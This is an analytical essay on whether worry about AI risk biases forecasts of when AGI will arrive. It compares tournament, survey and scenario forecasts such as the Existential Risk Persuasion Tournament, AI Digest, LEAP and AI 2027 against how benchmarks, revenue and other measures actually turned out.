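People who study AI risk carefully still disagree about how large it is. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for near-term events that would change their minds. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They expected the best test they found that would resolve by 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap.

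The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. Both are patterns from history, so consulting history more carefully won't settle which one applies. (The organisers chose participants who disagreed, so the size of the gap says little about experts in general.)

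The study also shows why a record of failed predictions of catastrophe is a doubtful guide to AI dates. People can think catastrophe unlikely and still expect highly capable AI. The two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160, yet both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They may still have disagreed about the decade in which this would happen, and they did disagree about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450.

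*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, draws lessons for AI safety from the climate movement but lists several limits to the comparison. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Some people claim AI will cure cancer, a kind of benefit nobody claimed for fossil fuels. Climate scientists also had decades to build a consensus, and AI researchers may not have that long. This last difference matters most for forecasts, because many errors in climate projections only became visible after a decade or more of measurements.

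### How incentives shade a date

A forecaster can believe one thing and sensibly report another without lying about any fact. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 75% within 25, but has to publish one date. Suppose also that each year the date is too early hurts the forecaster three times as much as each year it is too late, perhaps because colleagues mock false alarms.

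Let *F* be the forecaster's own probability that AGI will have arrived by the published date. Moving the date one year later saves 3 units if AGI hasn't arrived by then, which has probability 1 − *F*, and costs 1 unit if it has. The move is worth making as long as

3(1 − *F*) > *F*,

and it stops being worthwhile when *F* = 3/4. The best date to report is therefore the 75th percentile of belief, 25 years away. With the costs reversed, the condition becomes (1 − *F*) > 3*F*, the best date is the 25th percentile, and the same person reports 4 years. In general,

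*F* = cost of a year too early ÷ (cost of a year too early + cost of a year too late).

At the end of 2026, this forecaster could publish 2051 or 2030, depending on the audience, while privately holding a median of 2036.

Attention can have the same effect as a penalty. *The psychology of AI doom* describes people who began with mild statements about AI's dangers, got praise and attention for them, and became more alarmist. Some then stayed alarmist to be consistent. Unlike the penalty for an error, this reward comes immediately and doesn't depend on what happens later. Suppose early and late errors both carry a penalty of 1 unit a year, but the forecaster gains half a unit of attention for every year sooner the forecast is. Moving the date later then benefits the forecaster only while 1 − *F* > *F* + 0.5, so the best date is again the 25th percentile. A fairly small bonus for drama is enough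 to make a forecaster whose median is ten years publish a forecast of four.

The shift is this large because the forecaster is so uncertain. If the same person had given a 25% chance within 9 years, 50% within 10 and 75% within 12, the incentives could have moved the date by only a year or two. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should hold wide distributions for AI and stop trying to choose between short and long timelines. That seems right, but a wide distribution also makes any single published year more sensitive to its author's incentives. Readers can guard against this by asking for the 25th and 75th percentiles along with the median.

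In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster has described a real adjustment of this kind. Their published probabilities are closer to their personal view than to the view they hold after considering other people's opinions, which has a somewhat later median. They do this to avoid "deference cascades," in which forecasters copy one another and count the same opinion several times, and not because of fear or fame. The forecaster thinks the difference is small.

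The public can also hear a biased date when every forecaster is honest. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, someone asked whether the short timeline in *AI 2027* was sincere or meant to frighten readers. One of its co-authors replied that he had honestly believed it. Another commenter said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely. This surprised the post's writer, who had heard almost entirely about the next few years. Short forecasts had been getting more attention. If five honest forecasters have medians of 2028, 2031, 2035, 2040 and 2050, and only the first gets a polished website and a popular video, the public hears 2028, seven years earlier than the middle forecast of 2035.

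### Comparing the precedents with AI

The table compares the three earlier cases with AI on features that might affect the direction of error.

| | Climate assessments | Famine forecasts | Nuclear warnings | AI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Large panel, by consensus | One or two people | A board for the Clock, individuals for dates | Individuals, small teams, surveys and panels |
| Penalty for a false alarm | High | Low | Low | Differs between groups |
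| Speed of feedback | Slow, but measurements every year | Fast, through harvest figures | Almost none for war | Fast for test scores, none for AGI until it arrives |
| Basis | Physical models with gaps | Narrative and extrapolation | Judgement | Trends, simple models and judgement |
| Subject | Physical change | Harm | Harm, and who has the bomb | Capability |

Ehrlich is the clearest case of a forecaster who faced little penalty for being wrong. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* quotes his 2022 tweet arguing that if he was always wrong, so was science, since peer reviewers had approved his work and he had received nearly every scientific honour.

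The table compares only three cases on five features, and the climate assessments differ from the famine forecasts on every row, so it can't show which feature matters. It doesn't establish that consensus and high penalties produce caution, or that lone authors with little to lose produce alarm. It therefore gives little basis for predicting which way AI forecasts lean from their authors' circumstances.

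The cases are also famous, and fame depends partly on the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 warnings come true, and that 30% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones become famous. Then 15 of the 20 famous warnings are false, though only half of all warnings are. Even an unbiased sample of three would be very small. If the direction of error were a coin toss, all three cases would err in the same direction a quarter of the time, and these three don't.

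The forecasters' methods explain their errors better than their motives do. IPCC scientists, Hansen, Ehrlich and Allison all wanted to prevent harm, and nearly all of them thought governments were doing too little. If wanting to prevent harm pushed forecasts toward alarm, it should have raised the sea-level projections published in 2001 and 2007, but those were too low. The mistakes in method are easier to identify. The IPCC left out ice processes that it couldn't model, Wadhams extended a curve, and Ehrlich ignored adaptation. A critic of a particular AI date would therefore do better to look for such mistakes than to question its author's motives.

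The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that an AI timeline forecasts what a technology will be able to do, while most famous failed warnings forecast harm. Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth and Snow was right about China's bomb, but both were wrong about the harm they predicted. By analogy, an AI forecaster might be right about the date of AGI and wrong about a takeover. This analogy is weak evidence, though, because Kennedy and Lugar's experts also overestimated how many countries would get the bomb.

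This difference also makes it harder to excuse a missed AI forecast by saying that the warning worked. Heeding a warning about famine can prevent the deaths even as the population keeps growing, but if people respond to a warning about AI by making it safer, AGI can still arrive on the forecast date. The warning excuses a missed date only if it slowed development. *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks how anyone could tell a distorted forecast from one that changed its own outcome. Most of the evidence would come from spending on computing power, the number of large training runs and any pauses in them. If companies kept investing at the rate the forecast assumed, the forecaster can't credit the warning for the delay.

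Warnings might even bring AGI closer. The same writer suspects that some efforts to reduce AI risk sped up development, and credits a training centre close to the AI safety community with a key role in inspiring Musk to help create OpenAI. To investors, a forecast that AGI is near also means that large profits are near. Ehrlich's book didn't make famine more profitable, so we can't use the famine record to estimate how large this effect could be.

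### Predictions for five kinds of forecaster

The three precedents point in different directions, so they are more useful for predicting how particular groups will err than for discounting every AI timeline forecast by the same amount. Each of the five predictions below could easily be wrong.

Official reports on AI most resemble IPCC assessments. Both have many authors, a reviewed text and critics ready to attack a false alarm. If omission caused the IPCC's underestimates, official AI reports should do well on trends that their authors can plot and badly on effects they can't model, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. Between one edition and the next, the capabilities that arrive after the authors left them out or treated them as distant should outnumber those that the authors treated as imminent but that fail to arrive.

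Respondents to expert surveys answer alone, so they face no such pressure to agree. The nearest precedent is the nuclear surveys, in which experts expected far too many new nuclear states. If AI surveys err in the same way, the median dates that researchers give for particular milestones should usually pass before AI reaches them. The history of failed hype predicts the opposite, so checking survey forecasts against outcomes can help decide between the two. Scientific American suggested that a survey of 2,778 researchers may have leaned toward alarm, pointing to the 5% chance of extinction that made headlines. Even if it did, the same researchers could have been too cautious about dates.

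Scenario authors work alone or in small teams, tell a story and get more attention if they predict an earlier date. Ehrlich and Wadhams worked in similar conditions, and both predicted dates that were too early. Most dated events in a published AI scenario should therefore happen later than predicted, if at all. The errors should also grow along the chain of events, because people adapt and each step depends on the ones before it. Predictions about computing power should have the smallest errors, followed by those about AI's abilities and then those about its effects on society.

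Campaigners who set dates for catastrophe have the worst precedent, with 48 failures out of 48 in Rode and Fischbeck's collection of climate predictions. If AI follows this precedent, nearly all dated warnings of catastrophe will expire without one, and new warnings with later dates will replace them. A fair test would collect the warnings before they fall due and include reassurances from the same years. Thresholds may also cause problems for campaigners. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how many people came to see 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science never described one. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. AI will probably reach AGI without any visible disaster that year, so if campaigners treat AGI as a similar threshold, the public may conclude that the danger was imaginary.

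Lab staff have incentives both to exaggerate and to understate AI risk. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely read Hubinger's estimate as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If it was a blunder, candour hurts the company and staff normally understate the risk, whereas if it was marketing, they exaggerate it. The incentive to promise powerful AI soon is clearer, because investors pay for future products. Forethought reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers genius-level AI almost certain within about five years. If commercial pressure pulls such forecasts earlier, executives should give earlier dates than their own researchers do in anonymous surveys, and staff should give later dates after they leave. Coxon kept warning after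 he resigned, which is some evidence that he wasn't marketing, although former employees often still own shares.

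## AI forecasts scored in tournaments and surveys

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but since 2022 several organisations have collected AI forecasts with shorter deadlines, many of which have passed. Some of the forecasters think AI may well kill everyone and others give that almost no chance, so the results can also help show whether people who worry about AI expect too much progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

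Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters and the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

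Four of those outcomes were advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
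| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progressed faster than either group expected, so both erred toward caution, the superforecasters by more. How much more we should now trust the experts depends on whether the four outcomes are separate pieces of evidence. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts gave the whole set a probability of

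0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020,

which is about 65 times the superforecasters' 0.000031. But improvements in language models lay behind all four, so anyone who underestimated those models would have missed on everything at once. Taken singly, each outcome favours the experts by between two and four to one, and the right figure is probably closer to that than to 65.

The experts also expected more from climate technology than the superforecasters did, but here both groups were too optimistic and the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts' better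 results on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from new technology rather than better judgment about AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on the four AI outcomes.

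The organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on the early questions would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero. People who feared catastrophe were neither better nor worse forecasters in general. They could still have been better on AI, because someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen would have received a middling score.

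Group averages weakly suggest that forecasters who were more worried about AI also anticipated more of its progress. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the tournament's AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. The specialists had also expected more of the AI progress that followed.

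### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected AI soon

A survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers on AI, comes closer to testing the AI safety community itself. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to the organisers' interim report, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction.

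The research group Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. In the last column of the table below, a figure under 1 means respondents expected too little change, and a figure over 1 means they expected too much.

| Measure | At the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Forecast change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
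| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

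Respondents slightly underestimated progress on the five benchmarks, expecting on average 90% of the improvement that occurred. That is a good result for forecasts made a year ahead in a fast-moving field.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. These errors happened to offset each other in the overall median of 40%.

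The Cybench forecast was too low partly because respondents were given an out-of-date score. The organisers told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. But adding the 27-point gain they expected to 45% would still have given only 72%. Epoch AI concludes from respondents' written reasons that some failed to extend existing trends, and that others thought companies would be reluctant to publish scores that made their models look good at hacking.

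The revenue forecast also began from an old figure. The three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. People who doubt that benchmarks mean much often point to slow adoption, yet revenue was what this enthusiastic group underestimated most.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those probabilities add up to about one and a half expected increases, but Epoch AI counts three. Counting the weapons increase required some judgement, because OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025 and AI Digest had expected to leave that question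 unresolved. If Epoch AI was right to count it, people who were already worried about AI underestimated how soon it would help with weapons.

The forecasters badly overestimated public concern about AI, however. Some expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political issue within the year. People who think about AI risk every day may find it hard to imagine how little other people think about it.

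Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores on the benchmark questions were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, a trivial gap given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the first group expected human-level AI sooner because of a habit of exaggerating AI progress, its one-year forecasts should have been clearly worse.

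Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and every question was optional, so they weren't a random sample. People who volunteer to forecast Cybench scores probably follow AI unusually closely, so a campaigner or policy adviser with the same fears might have done much worse. Pielke's complaint about forecasters who check their own predictions also applies, since the AI Futures Project shares much of the respondents' outlook. The benchmark scores are public, but the choice of questions and the ruling on weapons were partly matters of opinion.

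### Forecasts for 2026 and the benchmarks now

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Most of its forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines, but AI progress has already exceeded some of them.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Luck could easily move a score on so few problems by several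 points, but it can hardly explain why the model reached the 2030 forecast five years early.

Another LEAP question used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, timed by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the published record had therefore covered

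(3.1 − 1.5) ÷ (3.4 − 1.5) ≈ 84%

of the rise that experts expected in more than eight months. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls joining LEAP's panel in August 2025 and forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The score passed 32% by the end of 2025 and stood at 94% by September 2026, leaving almost no room for improvement. AI companies' revenue has also repeatedly exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

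Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Most of his numerical forecasts that missed were too low. He attributes this to his habit of setting forecasts halfway between the fast progress since 2024 and the slower progress before it, in case the acceleration didn't last. That is a sensible way to treat a short trend, but it will underestimate progress for as long as the acceleration continues.

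In Todd's review, leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to review and included his own, so this finding is a rough guide rather than a tournament result. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now.

AI researchers' most striking forecasting error seems to have been about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which would make that date about 28 years too late. Embarrassment over earlier failed hype could explain such a late date, whereas the nuclear surveys would have suggested dates that were too early.

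People talk about this milestone because it was so surprising, but it can't represent the whole survey. The researchers' dates for narrower tasks haven't always been too late. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, asked about 18 of the same tasks in 2016 and again in 2022 and 2023. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them, which suggests that AI had progressed more slowly than some earlier respondents had hoped.

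### From test scores to AGI

Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what high benchmark scores mean than about how fast scores will rise. Both positions are compatible with rapidly rising scores, so the 2025 results can't show which of them is right.

The benchmark tasks are also simpler than real work. RE-Bench is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its seven tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many projects at once and millions of lines of code. An AI system could match experts on all seven tasks and still need people to decide what to study.

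Suppose someone in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, 24 years away, and then learns that benchmarks are improving twice as fast as they had assumed. If benchmarks measure every obstacle to AGI, the remaining time halves and the date moves to 2038. But if half of those 24 years were for obstacles that benchmarks don't measure, such as learning on the job, only the other 12 years are halved, and the date moves to 2044. Benchmark results don't show how much of the remaining time is for such obstacles, so they aren't enough to determine how far the forecast should move.

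Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on LEAP's panel raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' larger rise makes sense if their earlier forecasts were more cautious than the experts'. By 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median of 2047 compared with 2050.

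Those dates need careful reading. The Institute defined AGI as an affordable AI system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. It then asked for the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%, so 2050 is the midpoint only of the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To reach an overall chance of 50%, one needs

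0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%

of those futures. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it passes 62.5% in about 2057. That is roughly the year by which the panel's experts think AGI is more likely than not.

The 2022 tournament will provide another, slightly odd test in 2030. Participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would say by then that AGI existed. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

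### Whether worried people give earlier dates

In an old AI Impacts comparison of public predictions collected by MIRI, people who worked on AGI gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts attributed much of the gap to selection, because someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to choose to work on it. It concluded that experts' dates are probably too early by decades, but acknowledged that AGI researchers might simply have known more. The sample was tiny, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. Many people who build AGI also aren't especially worried about it.

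AI Impacts also had to assume that the field's average date was about right. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers go into AGI research because they expect AGI in 2040, and the other 80 expect it in 2060. The average is 2056. If AGI arrives then, the AGI researchers' forecast was 16 years too early and the others' was four years too late. If it arrives in 2035, the AGI researchers' forecast was five years too late and the others' was 25 years too late. The selection is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the AGI researchers are more accurate than the others.

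More recent forecasts show a similar gap, with some exceptions. The table gives median dates for human-level or transformative AI, most of them taken from Grace and colleagues. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky both worked for a large funder of AI safety research. Samotsvety is a team of experienced forecasters, and Metaculus is a public forecasting website.

| Forecasters | Year of forecast | Median date |
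|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | 2043 |
| Metaculus users | 2023 | 2039 |
| AI Digest respondents | 2024–25 | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | 2031 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2026 | 2050 |

Cotra's date was 20 years earlier than the one researchers gave in the same year, but Karnofsky's matched the researchers'. AI Digest's respondents gave a date about two decades earlier than LEAP's experts did, but only slightly earlier than that of Metaculus users, who had no particular reason to be worried. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, which is also far earlier than LEAP's experts expected.

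Question wording can produce gaps just as large, so a 20-year gap between two surveys could come entirely from the questions. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance, and others for its probability by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. The median was 2047 when they asked about machines doing every task and 2116 when they asked about every occupation, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that one LEAP question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 but no option for someone who expected none of them.

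In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers put human-level AI 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. These results don't fit some critics' suspicion that researchers always place AGI the same comfortable distance ahead. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the 2024 results with the phrase "sooner than we thought." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the latest medians reflect real progress or a long-standing tendency to put AGI 15 to 25 years away.

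Comparisons are more reliable when everyone answers the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, but its staff also have early access to its models and a financial interest in their success. Any of these could explain their answers.

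Academics were also more sceptical than researchers at AI companies that AI improving itself would cause explosive growth, in the 25 interviews with leading researchers reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so concern alone can't explain the difference. Concern is also now common in the field. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

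When worried people forecast earlier dates, they may be worried because they expect AI to advance soon. In LEAP's ninth survey, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Of two people who accepted these estimates, the one who expected rapid progress would see five times as much risk as the one who expected slow progress, even if fear influenced neither forecast.

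## Published AI dates and scenarios checked against events

Many predicted dates for advanced AI come from named people who volunteered them in essays, talks and scenarios. The oldest of these dates passed decades ago.

### Dates from the 1950s to 2001

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. That range ended in 2004 without the explosion he predicted. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

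Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed these forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the most quoted examples are unfair. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do," but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

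Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in machines within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, the median wait was

20 + 30 × (50 − 27) / 32 ≈ 42 years,

or until about 2014. That is at least 12 years too early for AGI, but 20 years later than the date Good had given two years before. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write a forecast down, and most early papers on AI gave no date at all. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) puts the effect of counting volunteered statements instead of survey answers at under a decade.

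The early dates were too early, often by decades. But the people who gave them mostly looked forward to AI, so their record is better evidence about people who build AI than about people who fear it. They also seem to have learned from it, since a later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. Of the 65 forecasts the search found in all, 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews. Muehlhauser therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

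Eliezer Yudkowsky's early dates are more relevant, because he went on to shape the AI safety community. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that this target was the probable deadline for building one before nanotechnology could destroy humanity, and "not the most likely date" for it to happen.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010." The whole range has passed, and his best guess was at least 16 years too early. In 1999 he had also guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and, by default, cause human extinction. The essay describes these examples as cherry-picked and acknowledges that a full review would be kinder to him. Yudkowsky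 was about 20 in 1999, and he has since disavowed his work from those years. At the time, he wanted superhuman AI to come soon to save people from nanotechnology, so fear of AI can't explain his AI dates. His nanotechnology forecast is a better example of expecting a feared technology too soon.

Not every date from that period has failed. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if AI surpassed people before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the range, which ends in four years, in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

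Yudkowsky now declines to give a date. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, compares their position to the physicist Leo Szilard's. In 1939 Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons, but could not have told it the first would be ready in six years. The comparison is fair, but their warning, like the Doomsday Clock, can't be scored for timing.

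### Kokotajlo's scenarios

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted language models that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says a reader who missed the date might take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history." Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he later joined Kokotajlo in writing *AI 2027*. The 2021 forecast was also easier to make because it mostly extended existing trends, while *AI 2027* tries to forecast what happens after AI begins to speed up its own development.

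Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues said their goal in *AI 2027* (2025) was predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers that anyone could check. In February 2026, they graded the first of these in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that overall, the forecast quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. One way to estimate a rough pace is to compare how long the same change took. In the scenario, the leading AI company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, which started at $300 billion, reached that valuation in October, after six months, giving a pace of 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33. Another way is to compare how much changed by the same date. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified,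 a test of real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, giving a pace of 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19.

Other measures did better. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although the authors doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace if the prediction is a central path from the authors' forecasting model, or 0.66 times if it is the curve they first published, which contained an error.

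The slowest important measure was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of the people developing it. The authors estimated that uplift had reached only 17% of what they had expected by then, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The evidence on uplift is also poor. A randomised trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed down programmers working on open-source software, while Anthropic's technical staff later told their employer that AI made them about twice as fast at coding.

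Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were about right. AI agents impressed people in demonstrations but struggled to attract regular users, as the authors had predicted. They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. They admitted that some of their correct predictions were easy because they were already true when published.

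The 65% comes from averaging within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a higher result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of this rise may come from changes in the grading. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and began to score public and internal uplift separately. Their largest error was now about how much the public would care about AI, the same mistake that AI Digest's respondents made. The scenario also has China merging its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

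### What a pace of 75% implies

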